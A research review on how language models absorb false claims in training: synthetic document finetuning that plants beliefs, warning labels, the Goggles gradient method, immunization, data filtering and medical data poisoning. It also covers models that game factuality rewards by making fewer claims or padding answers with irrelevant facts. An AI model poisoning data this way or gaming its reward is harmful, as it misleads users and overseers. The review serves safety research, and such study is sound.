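| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The model still preferred the newspaper details 64.8% of the time when the test statements imitated a novel, so it was not just matching their style. In the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. Preferring newspaper text gives a model some protection against learning a novelist's inventions as facts, but the protection is far from complete, and the model would also favor a hoax written as a news report.

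To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues attributed biographies to invented newspapers, using phrases such as "According to" and the newspaper's name. The newspapers formed two groups that always disagreed. For some people, extra biographies without a source supported one group or the other. For the rest, the model had only the two conflicting reports. When the extra biographies supported both groups equally, the model favored neither group's reports about the remaining people. When nine out of ten supported one group, the model clearly favored that group. It could even learn to favor certain issues of a single invented newspaper, when issues numbered below 1,000 agreed with the other biographies and later issues did not.

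Preferences from pretraining could change in the same way. The model's preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when the extra biographies supported both styles equally, and it reversed when nine out of ten supported the novels. Li and colleagues conclude that models favor features associated with agreement with the rest of the data. False claims can also have this agreement. A website that repeats "Elementary, my dear Watson" agrees with more of what people have written about Holmes than the Doyle society's correction does. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that an unreliable source could look reliable if enough other text supports its conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings.

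### Famous names that made no difference

If models learn more from credible sources, attributing a false claim to Harvard should make it easier to plant than attributing it to nobody. Slocum and colleagues tested this with synthetic document finetuning, the method they used to plant the claim that cakes bake at 450°F. They had Claude rewrite their finished documents in several versions, changing as little as possible besides the attributions. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third to no identifiable authority.

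The three versions were about equally effective at making the model treat the claims as true. A fourth version, which replaced technical terms with everyday language, lowered belief on some tests. The drop was largest on a test that gives the model highly technical text, so unfamiliar vocabulary may explain part of it. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, so the cause is harder to identify.

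Other features of the documents mattered much more. In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that contradicted parts of the invented background, mentioned the claim only vaguely and contained obvious placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the background substantially increased the model's belief in the claim, and so did stating the claim more directly. Making them more realistic helped much less. The importance of consistency fits Krestnikov's finding that models learn coherent errors about as readily as correct answers.

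### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what the model could learn about its sources during finetuning.

| Experiment | Sign of the source | Evidence of its reliability | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Random tag | Answers that fit one tag's definitions | Small |
| *Taken out of context* | Invented news source | Unsourced descriptions that mostly agree with it | Large |
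| Li and colleagues | Invented newspapers | Unsourced biographies that mostly agree with one group | Clear |
| Slocum and colleagues | People and institutions named in the text | None added | No clear effect |

In the first three, a simple marker predicted which statements would agree with other training text. Slocum and colleagues did not build in such a pattern for their authorities, so any advantage for the famous names had to come from pretraining. But a famous name in a document is weak evidence of where the document came from, since hoaxes also cite Harvard. Developers usually remove the web address, which would be better evidence. A model may therefore know a lot about Harvard without having learned that text mentioning it is especially worth internalizing.

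Heavy repetition may also have hidden an effect of source credibility. Slocum and colleagues usually finetuned on 40,000 documents that all supported the same claim, with no rival source in the finetuning data. In another test, the model already showed strong belief in the more plausible false claims after 10,000 documents. If credible sources mainly speed up learning, their effect might have been visible only with fewer documents. In the experiment with random tags, by contrast, each new alias had only one definition, which the model was trained on ten times.

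Researchers could test these explanations by first finetuning a model on text in which one institution is reliably right and another reliably wrong, then having both make new claims in realistic documents. If the missing record is the explanation, the reliable institution should have an advantage even with many documents. If repetition is the explanation, that advantage should shrink as the number of documents grows.

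### Larger models and pretraining

Recent work suggests that larger models don't automatically learn to use information about reliability. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found that even Qwen3.5-397B, with nearly 400 billion parameters, came to believe claims from documents that labeled them false. In a discussion of the results, one of the researchers suggested that models have seen too few documents with such labels to have learned how to adjust their beliefs in response. A small attempt to teach this skill had mixed or negative results.

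The same researcher proposed pretraining a model on labeled documents about many false claims, alongside ordinary documents that make clear the claims are false. This would resemble the first stage of the experiment with random tags, in which the model learned from the answers how far to trust each tag. A model that had learned to connect the label with false claims might then reject a new claim based on its label alone.

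In their work on metadata conditioning, Gao and colleagues showed that models can group pages by source even when random strings replace the web addresses. A model could therefore, in principle, learn during pretraining how reliable each source has been. But they measured performance on general tests, not whether the model learned more from a reliable site's later claims. Krasheninnikov and colleagues name real training data as an important next step, and there seems to be no published pretraining experiment that gives sources different records of accuracy and then compares how well a model internalizes their new claims.

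## What happens when training documents are labeled false or fictional

A source tag leaves the model to work out how reliable a source is. A developer can also attach a status label to a document, a sentence or two marking it as false, fictional or unreliable. Models easily understand such labels in a prompt, but models finetuned on labeled documents often come to believe the claims anyway. Training the model's response to a claim works better than labeling, and so does altering the training step itself.

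### Why a label ought to work

A warning at the top of a document can affect a model's predictions for every sentence below it. The model also gets practice with such warnings during pretraining, because satire sites, fact-checking articles and the opening pages of novels often include them.

The training objective doesn't prevent a model from learning a document's claims as fact when the document is labeled false or fictional. The label, like a source tag, is text that the model can use to predict the rest of the document. Suppose a labeled fake biography presents Sherlock Holmes as a real Victorian. The model can reduce its prediction error by making Holmes's existence more probable only after the label, or by making it more probable everywhere. If the finetuning data contain no unlabeled text about Holmes, both changes can reduce the error equally. The difference appears only when a user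 later asks about Holmes without the label. The objective therefore doesn't favor either change, and the outcome depends on which one training makes more easily.

### Telling belief from pretense

Slocum and colleagues tested labels in their study of how deeply models hold beliefs. They planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and sorted them into four classes by plausibility.

| Class | Example | What contradicts it |
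|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | News in the training data |
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |

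Each claim had 40,000 synthetic documents averaging about 500 tokens, for a total of about 20 million tokens. These documents all drew on one detailed account of a world in which the claim was true, with supporting evidence and consequences.

The first set of tests measured generality, meaning whether the model used the claim when the prompt didn't mention it. To test the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fit the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either.

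To test how robust the model's belief in a planted claim was, the researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text supporting the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. They then applied truth probes to the model's activations. A claim passed this test if the probe classified the planted version as true and the correct version as false.

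The finetuned models generally passed all three kinds of test, except on egregious claims. One model used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called the law false when asked to criticize a text about it. With longer reasoning, Qwen3-32B changed position in at most 10% of cases.

The original model behaved differently from the finetuned models when the researchers only instructed it to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly once they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. This suggests that the finetuned models were doing more than pretending, although a model trained to pretend might keep it up better than one following a prompt.

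A stricter probe test gave a more mixed result. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 topics with no planted claims. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes picked out most of the false claims, but they missed all those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Slocum and colleagues warn that the probes may have exploited quirks of the synthetic documents, which contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. So a probe's success in picking out a claim doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves it.

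### Warnings the model understands but doesn't heed

Slocum and colleagues tested labels by putting a warning at the top of every synthetic document. The short version identified the document as synthetic text inserted into training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarized the invented account and identified its false parts. Both reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous warning, which labeled the document a fake from "Makebelievistan", was no more effective.

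When the researchers asked the model whether the labeled documents were trustworthy, it easily found the warnings and identified the documents as false. Either it didn't use this ability during training, or it did and training changed its answers anyway.

The original Llama model rated the unlabeled synthetic documents on most topics as highly artificial, often nearly as artificial as documents with a warning, yet it still learned the claims. After finetuning, it rated the documents as more realistic, and for some plausible claims, as more realistic than genuine web pages. Training the model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining synthetic document finetuning didn't weaken its belief in the claims.

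Egregious claims may be different because they also contradict what the model has already learned. In a separate analysis, Slocum and colleagues compared the probability the original model assigned to the false answers with how well the claims took hold. On most tests, this initial probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims. The model has learned much less that would support a warning about a golfer's career decision than one about inverse cube gravity, which physics textbooks contradict.

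Another kind of label did change the models' behavior. Synthetic document finetuning tends to make a model bring up the planted subject where it doesn't belong. For example, a model that has learned a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval might mention the drug in career advice. Slocum and colleagues greatly reduced this tendency by mixing in ordinary web pages and starting each synthetic document with a fixed marker, which the model read but did not have to predict. The models still believed the planted claims about as strongly.

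The wording of a label may matter more than these results suggest. In preliminary experiments described on an online forum, simply stating that a document was false had little effect on the model's belief. Attributing the document to a well-known fiction author worked significantly better, as did quoting a credible expert who called it false. Both are closer to how real texts indicate that something is untrue. If the result held up, "a story by Arthur Conan Doyle" would be a better label for a Holmes novel than "the following is false". But the experimenter tested only one claim and later agreed that much of the difference came from phrasing. Any mention of athletics or medals had a large effect, so the model may have learned to reject that particular claim without learning to use labels in general.

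### Training a model to pretend

One of Slocum and colleagues' variations did prevent belief. They replaced the documents with synthetic conversations, each of which began with instructions that labeled the invented account false but told the assistant to act as if it were true. The assistant's replies did so. When the researchers tested the model without the instructions, it no longer treated the claims as true, however plausible they were.

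The conversational format doesn't explain this result. Conversations without an instruction to pretend could make the model believe a claim as effectively as documents did, provided the model learned to predict both the user's messages and the assistant's. Adding a plain warning to these conversations reduced belief only in egregious claims. The instruction to pretend was also less effective at the top of an ordinary document. It stopped the model from believing egregious claims and weakened belief in others on one of the harder tests, but it did not prevent belief in every claim.

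Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction switches the model into a role-playing mode. Training would then mostly change the parts of the model used for role-playing and leave its ordinary, truthful answers unchanged. This is a hypothesis, since they did not trace where the changes took place, but it fits the finding by Sturgeon and colleagues that training a model to play historical characters barely changed the readings of truth probes.

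A simpler possible explanation is that training stored little in the model's weights. The instructions contained the entire invented account, and the original model could already play along with such prompts, so it could predict the assistant's replies largely by reading the instructions. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the finetuned model to describe the account as a piece of fiction. The role-playing hypothesis would gain support if the model remembered the details, but if it remembered nothing, training had probably taught it very little.

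The difference matters because a useful model has to know what a story contains as well as that it is fiction.

### Editing the gradient instead of the text

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) tried to teach Qwen3-8B both a document's content and the fact that it is fictional. The work built on a study by Mayne and colleagues, whose documents included the claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-meter gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. Strongly worded labels came before and after each document. Models finetuned on such documents called the claims fictional only about 9% of the time.

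Mayne and colleagues had found the same weakness with behavior. According to Penman, a model finetuned on examples of misconduct labeled as forbidden adopted the misconduct almost as often as a model trained on the same examples without labels. Mayne and colleagues also found that a model can reach a state in which it follows the labels, but this state is unstable, and further finetuning moves the model out of it.

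Penman's method, Goggles, removes the labels and changes how the model learns from the text. The finetuning adjusts only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose original weights stay fixed. At each step k, ordinary finetuning calculates a gradient gₖ from the documents and uses it to update the adapter's weights φ. Goggles adds a correction rₖ first:

φₖ = Adam(φₖ₋₁, gₖ + rₖ),

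where Adam is a standard rule for turning gradients into weight changes. A set of small networks calculates the correction. For every token, these networks take in the model's activations, the gradient and the adapter's current contribution.

The networks have to learn which corrections lead to the right answers, and this requires two nested training loops. The inner loop finetunes an adapter on some documents, 20 steps at a time, while the networks correct each gradient. The outer loop checks the result and improves the networks. It compares the finetuned model with a "teacher", which is the original Qwen model with a prompt that contains the document's claims and identifies them as fictional. The finetuned model gets the same questions without this prompt. The outer loop then adjusts the networks to reduce

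KL(questions about the claims) + λ × KL(unrelated questions).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term is small when the finetuned model treats the claims as the teacher does. The second is small when its answers to unrelated questions stay close to the original model's. Penman gave the two terms equal weight by setting λ to 1.

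The training material was about 40,000 documents on 4,000 subjects, plus four of the six document sets from Mayne and colleagues. Penman kept the other two sets for testing. After the outer loop finished, the networks stayed fixed and could correct the gradients for documents they had never processed.

In two of the four tests, which used the Sheeran claim and an invented dentist in Portland, the model trained for 656 steps on about 10,000 unlabeled documents and a similar amount of ordinary text. The other two tests used runs of 20 steps for each of 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects. The table shows how often the finetuned models treated the content as false. In the "planted test" version, the teacher's prompt attributed the content to a safety evaluation by the research organization Redwood Research.

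| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled documents | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Labeled documents | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Goggles, "fictional" | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, "planted test" | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| In-context distillation | 95% | 100% | not tested | not tested |

Penman's overall figure for Goggles is about 91%. The four scores average 88% for the "fictional" version and 95% for the other. Labels made no clear difference, even for the outlandish claim about Sheeran. Slocum and colleagues, however, found that labels reduced belief in egregious claims. The two studies used different models, labels and tests, so it is unclear why their results differ.

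Goggles did not noticeably harm the model's other abilities. After training on the Sheeran documents, the model scored 70% on TruthfulQA, the same as the original model, and 46% on difficult science questions, compared with the original's 43%. The "planted test" version also taught the model something about where the claims came from. When rejecting claims, it mentioned the supposed source in 79% of answers about the dentist and 10% of answers about Sheeran, where more of the questions were ordinary factual ones. It never mentioned the source in reply to neutral questions.

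### A simpler method that works as well

In-context distillation, the last row of the table, trains the model on the documents in the usual way and, in the same run, trains it to match the teacher's answers to questions about them. It needs no correction networks. It worked about as well as Goggles on the Sheeran claim and better on the dentist.

The drawback of distillation is that every new subject needs its own questions and teacher's answers. Penman didn't try it on the 74 short tests because that would have required about 1,000 more questions. Goggles takes about 12 hours to set up on 16 high-end processors, or 190 processor-hours, but can then be used on any number of documents. A developer concerned about one or two false claims would probably be better off with distillation.

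The evidence behind Goggles's scores is also limited. Penman tested it on a single model with eight billion parameters and trained only adapters, so nobody knows whether it would work on larger models or when training changes all the weights. Each new model or message, such as "planted test" instead of "fictional", requires another round of outer-loop training. The reported margins of error come from shuffling the documents for one trained set of networks, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if Penman retrained the networks.

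Penman also reports that the model doesn't learn to treat the content as fictional if the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, is lower than it was when the networks were trained. But the Sheeran and dentist tests succeeded at a tenth of that earlier rate, so it is unclear when the problem arises.

Like a label, Goggles works only if the developer already knows which documents are false or fictional. This is harder to know for a convincing hoax than for a Holmes novel. The evaluation of Goggles relied on the model's answers to questions. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) found that such answers may not predict how a model will use a claim when making decisions.

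### Falsehoods as a vaccine

False claims can also be useful in training if the model learns to correct them. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose "immunizing" models by finetuning them on false claims paired with corrections. They argue that removing misinformation from the training data leaves a model with no practice at rejecting it. They also think that false claims share patterns of wording, such as vague appeals to "some experts" and questions that assume something false, so practice on some should help with others.

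In one experiment, researchers finetuned four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on 1,611 false claims from fact-checkers, each with a correction, and 30,609 ordinary questions with true answers. The false claims made up 5% of the examples. On average, the models rejected 45.8% of new false claims before finetuning and 76.0% after. Their TruthfulQA scores rose from 40.1% to 52.5%.

The benefit carried over to other subjects, though not completely. After training only on health claims, a model rejected 84.2% of new false claims about health, 68.5% of those about science and 61.8% of those about politics. Raza and colleagues also varied the share of false claims in the training data for one model, Mistral 7B:

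| False claims in the training data | New false claims rejected | TruthfulQA | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.5% | 42.3% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 64.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 79.0% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 56.8% | 55.2% |

They recommend between 5% and 10%, since larger doses add little and general knowledge begins to suffer.

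These results are compatible with the failure of warnings on documents. Slocum and colleagues trained their model to predict the false account thousands of times, with a warning above it. In immunization, the model is given the false claim and learns to produce the correction. In-context distillation has a similar advantage because the model learns to describe the planted content as fictional. Raza and colleagues consider explicit labels essential to keep immunization from poisoning the model, but the other experiments suggest that the response the model learns to give matters more than the label.

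The evidence for immunization has some gaps. The rejection test contained only false claims, so a model could improve its score by rejecting more claims of every kind. Raza and colleagues acknowledge this risk and give the example of a model that refuses to discuss vaccines at all. They also compared the immunized models only with the original ones, not with models finetuned on the ordinary questions alone, so the false claims may not account for the whole gain. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, included such a control when they trained two small models to refuse false notices. Harmful actions in response to real attacks fell from 97% to 27% in one model and from 99% to 16% in the other. The protection was weaker when the models did not first rate each notice's credibility.

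Immunization also addresses a different problem from Goggles. It teaches a model to respond well when a user presents a false claim, but Raza and colleagues did not test whether an immunized model would come to believe a new falsehood after training on thousands of documents that assert it.

### From finetuning to pretraining

All these experiments finetuned pretrained models. They show that a model can understand a label in context yet not heed it during finetuning. They provide less evidence about what would happen if labels were present from the start of pretraining.

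Finetuning on a single claim concentrates the training data on that claim. In pretraining, documents about it are scattered among billions of others, some of which contradict it. If models were pretrained on labeled falsehoods alongside documents that refute them, as proposed, these contradictions would make training favor using the labels, which the finetuning experiments did not do.

Planting a claim takes little text by the standards of pretraining. Slocum and colleagues found that belief typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. The web could easily contain that much text about a popular conspiracy theory. But the documents in the study came together at the end of the model's training, and the same number spread throughout pretraining might have a weaker effect.

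The documents also differ from most fiction, because nearly everything in them except the label presents the claim as fact. A Holmes novel has a narrator, dialogue and chapters, and the pretraining data also include encyclopedia articles and reviews that describe Holmes as Doyle's creation. A model that ignores one sentence at the top of a fake news report could still learn from these signs that Holmes is fictional. The finetuning results are more relevant to a hoax that circulates with a short correction, because the correction may be the only sign in the text that the claim is false.

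## Cross-checking the material a model is trained on

Status labels and Goggles help only if a developer already knows which training documents are false. To find out, the developer has to compare the documents' claims with a database, other documents or another model's answers. Developers routinely filter training text for quality, but the filters don't test whether claims are true. Checking every claim in trillions of tokens would be extremely expensive. Fact-checking is more practical later in training, when developers can use a checker to score a model's answers and reward the better ones.

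### What quality filters measure

Suppose a well-written online biography of Arthur Conan Doyle contains one mistake, the claim that Holmes says "Elementary, my dear Watson" in *A Study in Scarlet*. A developer would probably get the page from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five standard filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from this archive.

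| Filter | What a page needs to pass | Text left |
|---|---|---|
| Common words | At least two uses of words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Few repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | A high score from a language classifier | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | All of the above and similar tests | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb's tests, no duplicates and a high score from a quality classifier | 2.1% |

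The Doyle page would probably pass every one, because none of them compares its claims with anything.

Many developers also score pages for educational value. For the German-language model in *From Data to Device* (2026), a language model rated a sample of pages from 0 to 5, and the developers trained a classifier that needs much less compute to predict ratings for the rest. Such classifiers respond partly to style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rephrasing a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to get it into the training data. The Doyle page might therefore score higher than a rambling forum post that points out that the quotation isn't in the stories.

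*Edu-QuRating* (2026) scores documents for "Factual Accuracy", lesson engagement and pedagogical structure, and the researchers kept only those above the median on all three. But the accuracy score comes from a classifier that imitates a language model's comparisons between texts, so it reflects how accurate a document seems to a model.

Large models may eventually do better without quality filters. When Mohri and colleagues trained models repeatedly on their sample, those with at least 330 million parameters ended up predicting other text better if the sample was unfiltered. Most of these models even benefited from extra pages with the words in random order. The experiment doesn't show whether the models learned more falsehoods, since a well-written false page can improve a model's predictions of grammar and vocabulary. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that false text could do harm if it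 looked just like high-quality text, but they report no sign of large amounts of it in Common Crawl.

### From pages to claims

To check the Doyle page, a developer would first split it into atomic facts, which are short statements that make sense on their own, such as "Arthur Conan Doyle was born in 1859". Software would then search for evidence about each fact and judge whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it or does neither.

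Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) applied this process to Wikipedia in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. GPT-4o split 10,000 short passages into 89,300 facts, or about nine per passage. Annotators then checked some of these facts, taking an average of 6.5 minutes per fact even though software had already gathered the evidence and set out the arguments on both sides.

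The researchers' estimates imply that English Wikipedia contains about 2.4 billion facts. At 6.5 minutes each, checking them all would take about 260 million hours, or a year's work for 130,000 people. Wikipedia is a small part of a large model's training data. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. A review of security in medical AI, *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, concludes that experts can't realistically screen whole training sets. Software would have to do most of the checking, and it makes many mistakes.

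### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Semnani and colleagues built a system called CLAIRE to find places where Wikipedia contradicts itself. It uses a language model to search the encyclopedia in several rounds, distinguish people who share a name, and score how likely a fact is to conflict with another. CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed that 23 of these were contradictions. The researchers estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia conflict with other information in it, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. For example, one article says the architect Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, but the birth date in his own article would make him 34.

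For a harder test, the researchers assembled 955 facts, about a third of which conflicted with other parts of Wikipedia. On the half reserved for testing, CLAIRE classified 69.3% correctly. Labeling every fact consistent would have been correct 59% of the time. The system often mixed up people or things with the same name, and it sometimes treated a rounded number or a figure from a different year as a contradiction. It could also confuse beliefs with facts, such as by treating "Alice believes Earth is flat" as a contradiction of "Bob believes Earth is round". A checker that makes this mistake would have trouble with novels, where characters often disagree.

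These results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may do better. CLAIRE was already useful as an assistant. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with it than with their usual tools.

A contradiction suggests that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which statement to correct. Searching for contradictions also can't find an error that no other document contradicts. If every page in a collection wrongly attributed "Elementary, my dear Watson" to Doyle's stories, the search would find nothing. A checker that stops at the first supporting passage can miss even an error that other pages contradict. Semnani and colleagues found that other parts of Wikipedia contradict 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported by Wikipedia in FEVEROUS, a widely used fact-checking test.

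### Poisoned medical text

A small amount of false text can affect a model even when most of its training data are sound. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues planted AI-generated medical misinformation in the Pile, a popular training set. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful output, according to NYU Langone, the medical center behind the study. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that one million false tokens out of 100 billion led to 4.8% more harmful content. Those tokens were spread across 2,000 articles that cost about $5 to generate. Common medical benchmarks did not reveal anything wrong with the poisoned models.

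The number of documents is at the low end of what Slocum and colleagues needed to plant a false claim by finetuning. But the false articles here were a tiny fraction of a much larger training set, which may be why the effect was fairly small. The two studies are hard to compare directly because Slocum and colleagues measured belief in a particular claim, while this study measured the amount of harmful content.

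As a defense, Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the relationships between them, such as which drugs treat which diseases. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a press account of the study, reports that this could catch about nine tenths of the harmful content. In principle, a developer could screen training documents in the same way. The method suits medicine because experts have already recorded many of the important relationships in a standard form. Even in medicine, a correct new finding could fail the check if the graph didn't yet include it. Outside medicine, few databases would record what Holmes says in a particular novel.

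### Keep, rewrite, tag or drop

If a check raises doubts about the Doyle page, the developer could drop it, but that would also remove its accurate information, and the model might still learn the misquotation elsewhere. In *Rewriting History* (2025), adding pretraining documents relevant to a fact generally helped models learn it and removing them hindered it, but models sometimes learned a fact even after researchers had removed the documents they found about it. The developer could instead keep the page and add a tag, though the finetuning experiments suggest that a plain warning would often have little effect.

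Rewriting the page could correct the mistake and keep everything else. Developers already use language models to rewrite training text on a large scale, but usually for other reasons. The Kimi K2 team wanted the model to learn more from a limited supply of good text without training it on the same wording repeatedly. Their software splits a long document into segments, has a language model rephrase each one in a new style or from a new perspective, and joins the results. It then compares each rewritten passage with the original to check that the meaning is unchanged.

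The team tested this on an early version of the model, using text from Wikipedia and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Training text | Passes over the text | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rephrased versions | 1 | 28.94% |

Comparing a rewrite with the original protects against errors that the rewriting model introduces, but not against errors already in the original. A faithful rewrite of the Doyle page would keep the misquotation, and ten rewrites would word it in ten different ways. In experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, models learned invented facts best from varied documents, so rephrasing could make a model more likely to learn the error. The Kimi K2 team also reports validating the correctness of its data, but its experiment measured only the effect of rephrasing. The team says that preserving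 factual accuracy across different kinds of text remains a challenge, and it rephrased each of its large collections at most twice.

Rewriting can also remove clues about a text's origin. *From Data to Device* describes rephrasing pages that fell just short of high educational quality. If a rewrite makes a forum post read like a textbook, it removes the informal style that might have signaled to the model that the post was less reliable.

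Outsiders can rarely tell how much fact-checking a developer has done. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored 41 model releases, or groups of related releases, on 24 criteria for disclosing information about pretraining. Those that shared only the model's weights met about five criteria on average, compared with 16 for fully open projects. There also seems to be no published experiment comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without fact-checked pretraining data. *Edu-QuRating* comes closest, but its filter combines accuracy with two other qualities, so a comparison with unfiltered data can't isolate the effect of accuracy.

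### Turning verdicts into a training signal

A developer can get much more out of a fact-checker by applying it to the model's own answers, because a few thousand answers may be enough to change how the model behaves. An early version of this method appeared in Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, such as a request for a short biography.
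2. Another model splits each answer into atomic claims.
3. A checker scores every claim, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The researchers pair up the answers and finetune the model to favor the higher-scoring one in each pair.

Ten biographies of one person make 45 pairs. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the training penalty is

−log σ(β [log(P(w) / P₀(w)) − log(P(l) / P₀(l))]).

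P is the probability that the model now gives an answer, P₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior.

Tian and colleagues tried two checkers. One used a small model to judge whether Wikipedia supported each claim. The other used no outside evidence. It turned the claim into a question, had a model answer the question 20 times, and took the share of the most common answer as the score. If the claim was that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello, the question would be what instrument he plays, and 18 matching answers out of 20 would give a score of 0.9. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

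| Training | Correct and incorrect claims per biography | Accuracy, biographies | Accuracy, medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 12.2 and 5.2 | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| Rewarding support from Wikipedia | 17.1 and 2.0 | 89.5% | 78.3% |
| Rewarding consistent answers | 11.3 and 2.1 | 84.6% | 70.4% |

An automatic checker produced these figures, so Tian and colleagues also had people check answers from an older Llama model trained with the Wikipedia scores. For biographies, people found a gain of 26 points, close to the automatic checker's 25. For medical answers, they found a gain of 18 points, so the automatic checker's figure of 27 was too high.

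With this approach, the better of two answers can still contain false sentences, and training makes those more probable too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) leaves such sentences out of the calculation. On a set of biographies, this raised the factuality score of Llama 3.1 8B from 30.3% to 39.4%, compared with 38.0% for the method of Tian and colleagues.

### How a model can game a factuality reward

The simplest way to avoid false claims is to make fewer claims. An answer with one true statement has perfect precision, meaning all its claims are correct, but it may be useless to someone who wanted a biography. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering. They first finetuned it on the most precise of ten answers to each prompt. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of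 correct claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

They then used online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The checker was a version of VeriScore, a program that extracts claims and compares them with Google search results. For an answer with T claims, F of which the search results support, the reward is

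F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB.

The first term measures precision, with 1 added so that the formula also works for an answer without any claims. The second rewards detail. In the third, B is 1 if another model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance.

Suppose one answer makes 10 claims, all correct, and another makes 50, of which 40 are correct. The first term is 0.91 for the short answer and 0.78 for the long one, so a reward for precision alone favors the short answer. With λ at 0.1, the totals before the relevance bonus are 1.15 and 1.16, so the long answer is slightly ahead.

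A reward for detail creates another loophole, because the model can add true statements that have nothing to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was supposed to explain who Leon Wildes was. It identified him as an immigration attorney, explained that it had few details about his work, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term discourages this. Chen and colleagues compared several versions of the reward, averaging the results over six sets of questions:

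| What the reward includes | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and some detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, some detail (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

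The version with the highest precision also had the least helpful answers, but it would have looked best to someone who compared only precision and the number of correct claims. Rewarding precision alone did not reduce the number of correct claims in this experiment, but it made the answers less relevant. Chen and colleagues rewarded their main model for precision and relevance, with no separate reward for detail. That model was still far from reliable, since the search results supported only 47.1% of the claims in its biographies.

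The reward also does little to encourage a model to answer "I don't know". An answer with no claims scores zero for precision and detail, as does one whose claims are all false. A model with no information about a person therefore loses nothing on those two terms by guessing, and it gains if one guess is right. Only the relevance term could favor "I don't know" over a guess.

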